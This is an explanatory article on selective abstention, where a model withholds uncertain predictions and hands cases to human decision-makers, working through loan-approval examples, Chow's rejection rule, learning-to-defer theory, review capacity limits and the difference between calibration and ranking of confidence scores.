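# Sending uncertain model predictions to human decision-makers: does it reduce errors?

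## What selective abstention is and why it seems right

Under selective abstention, a system withholds a model's prediction when the model's uncertainty about a case passes a set threshold, and a person decides the case without it. Researchers have proposed this rule, or similar ones, for medicine, lending, criminal justice and other fields where a wrong prediction can deprive someone of a treatment, a loan or their liberty. Its other names include the reject option, selective prediction and algorithmic resignation. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that Chow and Hellman were already studying the idea in 1970.

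Suppose a bank uses a model, trained on its past customers, to help its loan officers. A woman applies for a loan, and the model gives a probability of 0.58 that she will repay. Under the bank's rule, that is too uncertain to show, so the officer who opens her file sees, in place of a prediction, a notice that the model has abstained. He reads the application, sees two missed payments last year and a job that began four months ago, and turns her down. Earlier that morning, he had opened the file of an applicant with a probability of 0.85. The screen showed "low risk" before he began to read, and he approved the loan. The two applicants went through different processes, and the bank will never learn whether the woman would have repaid.

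### How the threshold works

A predicted probability is a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to an outcome. It means something only if the model is well calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the applicants who get 0.58, about 58 in 100 should go on to repay. To turn the probability into a measure of uncertainty, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of the rule under British discrimination law, use Shannon entropy, which has the bit as its unit. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* it is

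$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model gives a probability of 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5, where the model does no better than a coin flip. The woman's probability of 0.58 has an entropy of 0.98 bits, and the morning applicant's 0.85 has an entropy of 0.61 bits.

Suppose the bank sets its threshold at 0.9 bits. Solving *H(p)* = 0.9 gives two answers, about 0.32 and 0.68, and the model abstains for every probability between them. This uncertain band covers more than a third of the probability scale, even though the threshold is nine tenths of the maximum, because the entropy curve is nearly flat at the top. At 0.5 bits the band would run from 0.11 to 0.89. With only two possible outcomes, entropy adds no information to the probability itself, so the bank could get the same results at 0.9 bits by having the model abstain unless the likelier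 outcome has a probability above 0.68.

Choosing the threshold is a separate decision, which Sargeant and colleagues do not analyze. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe the usual methods. A designer can fix the coverage, which is the share of cases for which the model gives a prediction. For 80% coverage, the designer ranks a set of held-out cases by the model's confidence and sets the threshold just above the lowest fifth. A designer can also set a maximum error rate for the cases the model predicts, then find the largest coverage that meets it. Or the designer can assign each abstention a penalty, as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and have the model abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds that fraction. A penalty of 0.32 reproduces the bank's band.

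Entropy is highest at even odds, but a lender's approval threshold may be elsewhere. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will want a probability of repayment well above 0.5 before it lends. If its threshold is 0.80, an applicant at exactly 0.80 is the hardest to decide, but her entropy is 0.72 bits, which is too low for the model to abstain. Lenders had their own way of handling close calls well before the recent research. According to FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the American deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, some banks use "cut-off bands", ranges of credit scores within which a person gives the application additional review. A cut-off band sorts cases much as selective abstention does, but it does not by itself hide the score from the reviewer, and the reviewer decides unaided only if the score is hidden.

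### Two designs with different comparators

The same threshold can sit inside two quite different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

In the automation design, the model alone decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes this as a cascade in which the model either makes a prediction, which becomes the decision, or outputs PASS, which hands the case to a human decision-maker. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) uses a roughly similar process for federally insured mortgages, running applications through a scoring algorithm that returns "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, a loan rated "Accept" ordinarily needs no manual underwriting review, while a human underwriter must assess one rated "Refer". However, the algorithm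 sorts loans by credit history and application data, with no stated role for its own uncertainty, and HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny a mortgage on the score alone.

In the advice design, which the invented bank uses, a person decides every case but sees the prediction only when the model is confident. Sargeant and colleagues analyse this design, but most machine-learning work on abstention assumes the automation design.

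Whether selective abstention reduces errors depends on what would have happened to the uncertain cases without it. Under the automation design, the model would have decided them alone. Under the advice design, a person would have decided them after seeing the prediction. Suppose that on these cases the model is right 60% of the time, loan officers working unaided are right 65% of the time, and loan officers who see the prediction are right 70% of the time. Sending the cases to unaided officers then raises accuracy by five percentage points under the automation design and lowers it by five under the advice design. Evidence that people beat the model on uncertain cases therefore supports abstention under the automation design but doesn't establish whether it helps under the advice design.

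Selective abstention is also easy to confuse with overrides and bare refusals. In an override, a person sees the model's recommendation and decides against it, whereas an abstention gives the person no recommendation. In a bare refusal, the model abstains and nobody takes the case. Much of the theory doesn't cover what happens after the model abstains. In Hendrickx and colleagues' formal definition, for example, the model simply returns either a prediction or a symbol for "rejected". That may be enough for a chatbot that declines a question, but a loan application needs an answer, so the quality of the policy depends on whoever supplies that answer.

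Selective abstention also differs from human review of every case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems in which a person checks each prediction and may reject it from systems in which either the machine or the person decides each case, never both. The advice design has features of both, since the officer reviews the model's output on confident cases and works alone on uncertain ones. A gentler variant shows the uncertain prediction with a warning instead of hiding it.

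### Sources of uncertainty, and what a person can add

Models are uncertain for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a person is likely to do any better. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical files take out identical loans, and one repays while the other falls ill and defaults. More training data would not have helped the model predict which one would default. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system whose designers made it abstain for patients younger than any in the training data. Outcomes for these patients may still be predictable, and training the model on data from such patients would help.

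If an outcome really is a matter of chance, a person cannot predict it any better than a model can. Sargeant and colleagues make this point about their two case studies, credit and reoffending, where the outcome lies in the future. But an outcome may only look random because the model's data are incomplete. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that overlap between two classes can mean the inputs are missing a relevant feature. A human decision-maker may have that missing information.

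Private information is facts available to the person but not to the model. In the bank's case, the officer might telephone the woman's employer and learn that her job is permanent. Madras and colleagues include private information in their framework as a set of data available only to the human decision-maker. It is the most natural reason to expect a person to outperform a model trained on thousands of times more cases than the person has seen. The amount of private information varies between workplaces, and an officer who has only the form, with the same fields that went into the model, has none.

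It is hard to find out who was right because outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way, a problem called selective labels. In the standard example, bail, a judge finds out whether a defendant comes back to court only by releasing him. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a risk model is then both trained and tested only on released defendants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and relates it to verification bias, an older problem in medicine that arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

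Private information makes the problem worse, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. If the judge released people partly because of what he saw in the courtroom, then released and jailed defendants with the same written record may differ in ways the record does not show, and the outcomes of those released are a poor guide to what those jailed would have done. Lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they turn down. According to the FDIC manual, they usually fill in the missing outcomes by assumption, a practice called "reject inferencing", because lending to people they would otherwise reject just to improve a model would cost too much. The invented bank can count defaults among the uncertain applicants its officers approved, but it has no way to count how many of those they refused would have repaid.

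### The argument for the policy

Selective abstention is intuitively appealing. Ruggieri and Pugnana compare it to a doctor who holds back from a diagnosis when test results are contradictory. Hendrickx and colleagues list practical benefits: the model performs better on the cases it keeps, users trust it more because they see fewer of its mistakes, and human labour goes to a small number of cases. However, the model's performance on the cases it keeps can improve while the total number of errors rises.

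Bhatt and Sargeant make the clearest case for abstention as a safeguard in *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024), which proposes that organisations build limits on the use of AI into the systems themselves. They argue that people rely too heavily on model output and that showing them uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse, so an organisation should set a threshold of uncertainty beyond which its members decide for themselves. Two years later, in *Unequal Uncertainty*, they and four co-authors called the assumption that unaided judgement is preferable on uncertain cases "frequently unwarranted".

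Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Uncertainty marks the model's errors.
2. People err less than the model on the cases it is uncertain about.
3. People decide as well after an abstention as they would with no model.
4. Hiding the prediction loses nothing that would have helped.

Each has a weak reading that is easy to accept and a strong reading that the argument depends on. Calibration implies that a model errs more often when it is uncertain. A calibrated model is wrong between 32% and 50% of the time inside the bank's band, and less than 32% of the time outside it. Bhatt and Sargeant make a stronger claim when they describe well-calibrated systems as "confident when correct and uncertain when incorrect". A calibrated model is still right at least half the time inside the band, so many of the predictions it withholds are correct. It also makes some mistakes with high confidence,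 and abstention does not catch those.

People may also find the model's uncertain cases hard. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should predict despite its uncertainty. A fixed threshold cannot allow for this, since it depends only on the model. They show mathematically that a rule with a constant penalty for each abstention only matches a rule that accounts for the human decision-maker if that person's expected loss is the same on every case, which is true of few doctors or loan officers.

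Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, describe how researchers typically evaluate systems that abstain. Researchers collect decisions from people and from a model separately, on the same past cases, and then calculate what the two would have achieved together under some rule for dividing the work. For convenience, the calculation assumes that a clinician who learns that the model has abstained will decide exactly as if there were no model. But learning of the abstention may itself affect the decision. A loan officer may take it as a sign that something is wrong with the application, or may read the file more slowly.

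The bank's rule would hide a prediction of 0.67 for one applicant and show a prediction of 0.69 for another, though the two carry almost the same information. Sargeant and colleagues note that an uncertain prediction near the threshold can still anchor a more accurate decision. The woman's hidden prediction of 0.58 pointed weakly towards repayment, and an officer who had seen it might have weighed it against her two missed payments. Defenders of abstention can answer that he would have given it too much weight, but that depends on how people behave and could be true of only some officers.

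In its strong form, the argument is that abstention is a general safeguard, which an organisation can use wherever its model is uncertain without first measuring how well the people who will receive the cases perform. This claim depends on all four premises. A weaker claim, that abstention lowers errors in a particular hospital or bank, can hold even if one premise partly fails. For example, officers with enough private information might outperform the model by more than they lose by not seeing its prediction. But whether the weaker claim is true depends on the error rates of the model, of unaided people and of people who see the prediction, all measured on the same uncertain cases.

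## When deferral lowers the number of errors

Under the automation design, either the model or a person decides each case, so the total error has two parts. Let $k$ be the coverage, $m_K$ the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, and $u_D$ the error rate of people working unaided on the cases it defers. The error rate of the whole system is

$$E = k\,m_K + (1-k)\,u_D$$

If the model decided every case, its own error rate on the deferred cases, $m_D$, would replace $u_D$. Subtracting one total from the other gives the gain from deferral:

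$$(1-k)\,(m_D - u_D)$$

The model decides the kept cases with or without deferral, so its errors on them cancel out in the comparison. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gets the same result by adding up errors case by case. Moving from full automation to a division of labour changes the total error by human error minus model error, summed over the deferred cases.

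A model might handle 1,000 cases, of which it is confident about 800 and uncertain about 200. If it gets 5% of the confident cases and 35% of the uncertain ones wrong, it makes 40 errors on the first group and 70 on the second, for a total of 110. If the organisation sends the uncertain cases to staff who err on 20% of cases on average, it would expect 40 errors from them and a new total of 80. But the staff may make more than 40 errors, because the 20% is an average over all kinds of cases, and the cases that are hard for the model may be hard for them too.

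| Staff error rate on the 200 uncertain cases | Staff errors | Model errors on the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 35% | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 |

All four rows are consistent with the staff's average error rate of 20%, which they would have if, for example, they erred on 40% of the uncertain cases and 15% of the rest. In every row, the model errs on 5% of the cases it keeps, compared with 11% of all cases, even where the total number of errors rises.

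Average error rates can also make deferral look worse than it is. Staff with a 20% error rate would make 200 errors if they decided every case, while the model would make 110. Yet giving them the uncertain cases removes 10 of the model's errors if they get 30% of those cases wrong. A more skilled team might get 2.5% of the confident cases and 40% of the uncertain ones wrong. It would make 100 errors on its own, fewer than the model, but giving it the uncertain cases would raise the model's total from 110 to 120. The total would be lowest, at 90, if the team took the 800 cases the model is confident about and the model took the 200 it is unsure of, which is the reverse of selective abstention.

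Raghu and colleagues found that doctors can help an algorithm diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina even when they make more errors than it does. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, but the best division of the photographs between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. Some of that gain came from having several doctors grade each photograph assigned to doctors, which was possible because automating the rest freed up doctors' time. The result therefore doesn't show that a single doctor would have been more accurate than the algorithm on those photographs.

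For the advice design, the error rate of aided decisions on the uncertain cases, $a_D$, takes the place of $m_D$. If people treat the predictions they still see exactly as before, the gain from hiding the uncertain ones is

$$(1-k)\,(a_D - u_D)$$

The model's own error rate no longer appears in the formula, though it may affect $a_D$. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a theoretical treatment of the advice design, models an aided person's loss on each type of case as a weighted average of the person's unaided loss and the algorithm's. If staff err on 30% of the uncertain cases unaided, the model errs on 35%, and staff give their own judgement a weight of 0.6, aided decisions are wrong 32% of the time. Hiding the predictions then saves 4 errors, compared with 10 under the automation design. In such a model, hiding predictions helps only where the person beats the algorithm, so the effect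 always has the same direction under both designs. The direction can differ when aided people do better than either source alone, as in the previous section's example. If aided decisions are wrong 28% of the time, hiding the predictions adds 4 errors.

### Chow's rule

These formulas give the result once someone has divided the cases. The oldest rule for dividing them comes from machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical inference problem, with separate weights for the various types of error, for rejection and for correct recognition. The rule now named after him usually takes a simpler form, which later authors trace to his *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

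Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost $c$. If the likeliest outcome has probability $p_{\max}$, a prediction costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average, so the system should reject when

$$p_{\max} \le 1 - c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a rule for two outcomes, in which the system rejects a case when the probability lies between $c$ and $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 0.2, the system rejects cases between 0.2 and 0.8, and it needs to know only where a case falls relative to these limits. The bank's threshold in the previous section, set by a penalty for each abstention, applies this rule. If the penalty is above 0.5, the system should never reject, because guessing has a lower expected penalty.

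It is reasonable to assume a fixed penalty for each rejection when a machine reads characters, because a clerk can read nearly any character the machine rejects, and each takes about as long as another. When a model passes loan applications to a loan officer, the penalty has to include the officer's mistakes, which are more common on some applications than on others.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost $c(x)$ that can vary by case, where $x$ is the information the model has about the case. Replacing $c(x)$ with the officer's chance of error on each case turns Chow's rule into a rule for deferral. If that chance is the same on every case, $c(x)$ is a constant and the original rule is correct. Madras and colleagues prove the theorem mentioned in the previous section this way, since the losses of the two kinds of system differ only in that term.

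Suppose officers err on 30% of cases on average, and the bank sets $c$ at 0.30. One applicant has a probability of 0.65, so the model has a 35% chance of being wrong. The bank defers her application, although officers err on 45% of applications like hers. Another applicant has a probability of 0.75, so the model has a 25% chance of being wrong. The bank leaves his application to the model, although officers err on only 15% of applications like his. Each of these choices adds 0.1 errors on average, and no other fixed value of $c$ would send both applications to the better decision-maker. A fixed value can still work if human error varies too little to reverse the comparison with the model, but an organisation can't know that without measuring human error on different kinds of case.

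### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues call the alternative learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when every error counts the same, the best policy is to defer if

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the best prediction from $x$ is correct. The model's uncertainty affects only that side, so a case where this chance is 0.55 should stay with the model if the person has an even chance of getting it right, and a case where it is 0.90 should go to a person who is right 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast with Chow's rule, explaining that the best policy does not simply defer the cases where the model is most uncertain. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben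 and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the rule as deferring when labels are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert". It also applies the name "Chow's rule" to the comparison between model and expert, so a policy with that name may or may not take human error into account.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that if people have a lower expected loss than the model on any group of cases, however small, some way of dividing cases between them beats using the model alone. This result supports deferral in general, but it does not show that people do better on the cases above an uncertainty threshold.

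To apply the rule, a designer has to estimate the person's chance of being right on a new case before the person sees it. Mozannar and Sontag assume the designer has past cases that include the record, the true outcome and the expert's decision. A second model can use these to learn where the expert tends to be right. A radiology department may be able to assemble such data, but a bank lacks the true outcomes for applicants it refused, which is the selective labels problem.

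The estimate of human error also depends on whose predictions it uses. If ten loan officers assess the same file, their average prediction will usually be more accurate than a typical officer's, but only one of them will receive the file. Okati and colleagues show that replacing individual predictions with their average biases the estimate of the loss. With squared error, the biased estimate omits the variance between officers, so a policy based on it would defer too often, especially where officers disagree.

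So far the model has been fixed, but a designer who can retrain it has more to gain, because the model needn't learn to predict cases it won't have to decide. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups, an expert who is perfect on the majority group, and a model that can only separate outcomes with a straight line. Trained by itself, the model fits one line to both groups and probably fails on both. Trained together with the deferral rule, it fits the minority group well and leaves the majority to the expert. Okati and colleagues show more generally that a model trained to decide every case is suboptimal under deferral unless training on the cases it hands over would, on average, leave its parameters unchanged.

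### What can give a person the advantage

An officer with exactly the same information as the model can't beat the best possible model. Suppose the true probability of repayment, given everything in the file, is $p$, and the officer predicts repayment with probability $q$. Without further information his choice has no connection to the outcome beyond what is in the file, so his chance of being right is

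$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) \;\le\; \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

The left side is an average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. For the woman with a probability of 0.58, an officer who always predicts repayment is right 58% of the time, and one who sometimes predicts default is right less often. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this expression to explain why a person needs additional information to outperform the best predictor.

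Real models fall short of the best predictor, which gives people another opening. Imagine that the applicants with a prediction of 0.58 are really a mixture. Half have a 78% chance of repaying and half have a 38% chance. An officer who can tell them apart approves the better half and refuses the others, and he is right 70% of the time, while the model is right 58% of the time. How he tells them apart determines what kind of advantage he has:

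- If the difference is in the file and the model missed it, because it had too little data or was too simple, his advantage comes from the model's ignorance. A better model would remove it.
- If the difference comes out only when he telephones the employer, he has private information, and his advantage remains however well the model learns from the file.
- If the difference depends on who falls ill next year, he has no way to tell the applicants apart. He can be right 58% of the time at best, and deferral gains nothing.

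The entropy is 0.98 bits in all three situations, so a threshold on entropy can't distinguish them. Labelling the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic is of limited help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, arguing that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what data one can acquire. Some epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The same reasoning applies to deferral. A bank could collect a million more files with the same fields and still predict 0.58 for these applicants, whereas one call to an employer changes the estimate.

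Private information reduces errors only if it is strong enough to change the decision. Suppose the telephone call separates applicants with a 62% chance of repaying from applicants with a 54% chance. If all errors are equally bad, the officer should still approve both groups, and he is right 58% of the time, the same as the model.

Routing cases well is also hard when it depends on information the system doesn't have. Suppose officers are right 70% of the time when they can reach the employer and 50% when they can't, and the file doesn't indicate which it will be. If they reach half of employers, they are right 60% of the time on average, and the bank should defer all the 0.58 cases, although the model would have done better on half of them. If they reach only 30%, their average falls to 56% and the bank should defer none, which loses the officers' advantage on applicants whose employers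 would have answered. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral rule limited to the model's data can't match one that can use what the person sees, unless the hidden facts never change who is the better judge.

Loan default and reoffending are harder cases for deferral because they haven't happened yet when the decision is made. A doctor who is unsure whether a retinal photograph shows disease can order another test, since the disease is already there or it isn't. A loan officer can't test for a future default, but he may have better access than the model to evidence about it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that unaided people can foresee such outcomes any better than a model, but they allow that a judge may know about an offender's progress in rehabilitation or family circumstances that a model has not captured. The possible gain from deferral therefore depends on how much of the remaining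 uncertainty comes from facts that exist on the day of the decision, and on whether the job allows anyone to find them out.

### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats every error as equal, which few lenders or courts would accept. In Sargeant and colleagues' terms, a false negative in lending is an applicant whom the model rates as low risk and who defaults, and a false positive is a good applicant whom it rates as high risk. Let these errors cost $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$, and let a referral to an officer cost a fixed $r$. Approving an applicant whose probability of repayment is $p$ then costs $(1-p)\,C_{FN}$ on average, and refusing costs $p\,C_{FP}$. Referral is the cheapest of the three when

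$$\frac{r}{C_{FP}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{FN}}$$

Suppose a default costs the bank four times as much as a lost good customer, so that $C_{FN} = 4$ and $C_{FP} = 1$. Without referrals, the bank should approve applicants whose probability of repayment is above 0.80. With referrals at a cost of 0.4, it should refer everyone between 0.40 and 0.90. This band extends much further below the approval threshold than above it because wrongly refusing someone costs less than wrongly approving them. The bank's entropy rule misses the close calls near 0.80 and refers applicants at 0.35, whom the bank should refuse.

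When the two kinds of error have different costs, an officer's overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether he should get the case. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.58 probability of repaying. The model refuses them all, since 0.58 is below the 0.80 threshold, and makes 58 errors at a cost of 58. A cautious officer refuses 22 good applicants and approves 8 who default, which is 30 errors at a cost of 54. A generous officer also makes 30 errors, but he refuses 10 good applicants and approves 20 who default, at a cost of 90. Deferring to either officer nearly halves the number of errors, but only the cautious one saves the bank money, reducing the cost slightly from 58 to 54.

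How much an error matters may also depend on who made it. Raghu and colleagues add a weight for organisations that consider a machine's error worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. If machine errors count double in the example of 1,000 cases, and staff err on 30% of the uncertain cases and 17.5% of the rest, the weighted total is 220 errors for full automation and 200 for a fully human process. Deferring only the uncertain cases reduces it to 140, so using the model is still better than dropping it. Raghu and colleagues also found that their algorithm made no errors on a set of roughly 40% of retinal photographs, and automating those would be worthwhile at any weight.

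All these calculations need figures that organisations often don't have. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that costs are usually unknown and that Chow's rule also requires exact probabilities, which no real model supplies. It proposes setting limits on rejection rates instead. A bank can do this without estimating the cost of its errors, but it then can't be sure that the cases it refers are worth referring.

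### When people can take only so many cases

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider an organisation with a fixed budget for human review that wants as many correct decisions as possible. They calculate the value of reviewing a case as the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is highest at 0.5, and conclude that reviewers should take the cases nearest to 0.5. This is the usual uncertainty threshold, and it follows from their assumption that reviewers are perfect. If reviewers err at a rate $u(x)$, the value of a review falls to

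$$\min(p,\,1-p) - u(x)$$

which can be negative, and which may be highest well away from 0.5.

Okati and colleagues show which cases to defer when people also make mistakes. The organisation ranks cases by the model's expected loss minus the person's and defers from the top until it reaches its limit. With unlimited capacity, it defers every case where the difference is above zero. If it can't defer all of those cases, the required difference rises above zero, and some cases stay with the model even though a person would do better on them.

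Suppose the 200 uncertain cases in the running example consist of 100 applicants with short credit histories and 100 who are self-employed. The model errs on 37% of the applicants with short histories, and officers err on 36%. On the self-employed, the model errs on 33% and officers on 24%. Deferring all 200 cases prevents 10 errors, as before. If the officers have time for only 100, an uncertainty threshold sends them the applicants with short histories, where the model is least sure, and prevents 1 error. Ranking cases by the difference between the model's and the officers' error rates sends them the self-employed applicants and prevents 9 errors.

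Adding a cost to each review has much the same effect as limiting the number of reviews. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an extra cost of consulting the expert, and Soen and colleagues state the rule so that the system defers only if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least that cost. If an officer's time on one file is worth 0.05 of an error, the bank should send self-employed applicants to an officer and let the model decide on those with short histories, even with no limit on the number of reviews.

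The number of cases deferred can change how well people decide them. Raghu and colleagues model human error as a function of the effort spent on each case. If total effort is fixed, deferring half as many cases leaves twice as much effort for each. The human error rate in the formula then varies with the threshold, so the organisation can't measure it once and reuse it at any threshold.

A threshold that works in theory may be difficult to maintain in practice. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) lowered the uncertainty threshold of several image classifiers in 200 steps and found that small changes sometimes sharply increased the share of deferred images, in some cases to 100%. Systems that had learned when to defer at first deferred images that the model had got wrong, but their choices quickly got worse once they deferred about 15% of images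 in one case and 40% in another.

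## Do uncertainty scores find the model's mistakes?

The calculations so far used the model's true chance of being wrong on each case. In practice this chance must be estimated, and the first premise behind selective abstention is that the estimate is higher on cases the model gets wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own prediction. For the woman at 0.58, the model predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.58. For an applicant at 0.20, it predicts default with a confidence of 0.80. In these terms, calibration requires that, for every value of $p$,

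$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how much a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. To calculate it, an analyst groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group.

Ranking quality is how well a confidence score places correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, reports both calibration and AUROC because a score can be well calibrated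 and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 cases right. Model A is perfectly calibrated:

| Model A's confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 500 | 405 | 81% |
| 0.79 | 500 | 395 | 79% |

Model B is overconfident throughout, with a calibration error of 0.17:

| Model B's confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
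|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 325 | 65% |

Model A has an AUROC of 0.52 and model B has 0.73. If each abstains on the half of cases where it is less confident, the error rate on the remaining cases falls from 20% to 19% for model A and from 20% to 5% for model B. Model B is therefore much the better candidate for abstention, but only if the designer uses its confidence scores to rank cases and doesn't read them as probabilities. Its scores are never below 0.90, so a rule to abstain below that threshold would never take effect.

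Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a real case like model B in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model, to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its probability of settling each one. Across the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only 9, or about 10%. However, it settled 3 of the 8 problems it had given a probability between 0.80 and 0.89, compared with only 2 of the 42 it had given a probability below 0.60. The AUROC was 0.714, which is a rough estimate because the model settled so few problems.

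Designers can repair calibration after training by comparing confidence with results on held-out cases and adjusting the numbers. The usual adjustments apply one rule to every case, so the cases stay in the same order or close to it. Rabanser's doctoral thesis on selective prediction, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), concludes that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 placements right in a task with images, with an average confidence of 97%. Recalibration lowered average confidence to 53% and calibration error from 0.442 to 0.157, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.623.

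Whether an organisation needs calibrated probabilities depends on how it sets its threshold. A bank that refers a fixed share of applications to staff needs only scores that rank predictions well by their chance of error. If it uses Chow's rule, which compares the chance of error with the penalty for referring a case, it also needs calibrated probabilities. Calibration over all applicants doesn't guarantee calibration within each demographic group.

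### Reading a threshold from the curve

To see how well a score sorts a model's mistakes, a designer can plot error against coverage:

1. Take held-out cases with known outcomes and sort them from the highest confidence to the lowest.
2. Calculate the model's error rate on the most confident tenth, and plot it at 10% coverage.
3. Add the next tenth, recalculate the error rate for everything included so far, and continue until all the cases are in.
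4. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, find the largest coverage that meets it, and read off the confidence of the last case included. That confidence is the threshold.

For a model that is right on 80% of cases, a useless score gives a flat error curve at 20%. A perfect score would keep the curve at zero up to 80% coverage, because it would rank all the mistakes last. Real curves fall in between. Rabanser divides the gap between the real curve and the ideal one into five sources, including randomness in the outcome, the model's limits and poor ranking.

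*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital patients to one of 12 care pathways. Its score combined the margin between the two most likely pathways with a measure of how much relevant evidence was in the patient's record.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate on the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
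| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

A hospital that accepts a 10% error rate would have to choose the 0.8 cutoff from this table, leaving its staff to assign 97% of patients themselves. The score separates good predictions from bad ones very well, but the model makes too few good ones to save much work.

Doku's theorem gives the condition under which raising the threshold never makes the kept predictions less accurate. Suppose the threshold goes up from $t_1$ to $t_2$, and a share $w$ of the cases kept before are still kept. If $A(t)$ is the accuracy on cases above a threshold and $A(t_1,t_2)$ is the accuracy on the cases just dropped, then

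$$A(t_1) = w\,A(t_2) + (1-w)\,A(t_1,t_2)$$

Accuracy therefore rises only if the model did worse on the dropped cases than it does on those that remain. It never falls as more cases are dropped if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a range of confidence where the model does better than it does on everything above that range. Doku admits that this amounts to requiring that "confidence means what it should", but the condition is useful in practice because a designer can check it on held-out data. The hospital model meets it, with accuracy rising across all five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest.

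A threshold can also meet its target on the data used to choose it but miss it on new cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. They chose thresholds on half of the audits and tested them on the other half, where a threshold passed only if a cautious lower estimate of reliability met the target. Of the thresholds chosen to just meet the target on the first half, 46% passed. Requiring a margin of five percentage points raised this to 95% but sent more audits to people.

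### What each score detects

The standard score for a classifier is its highest class probability, the measure of confidence used so far. With more than two outcomes, entropy can differ even when the highest probability is the same. A model that gives two diagnoses a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives three diagnoses 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but their best guesses are equally likely to be right. The highest probability is therefore the more direct measure for finding mistakes.

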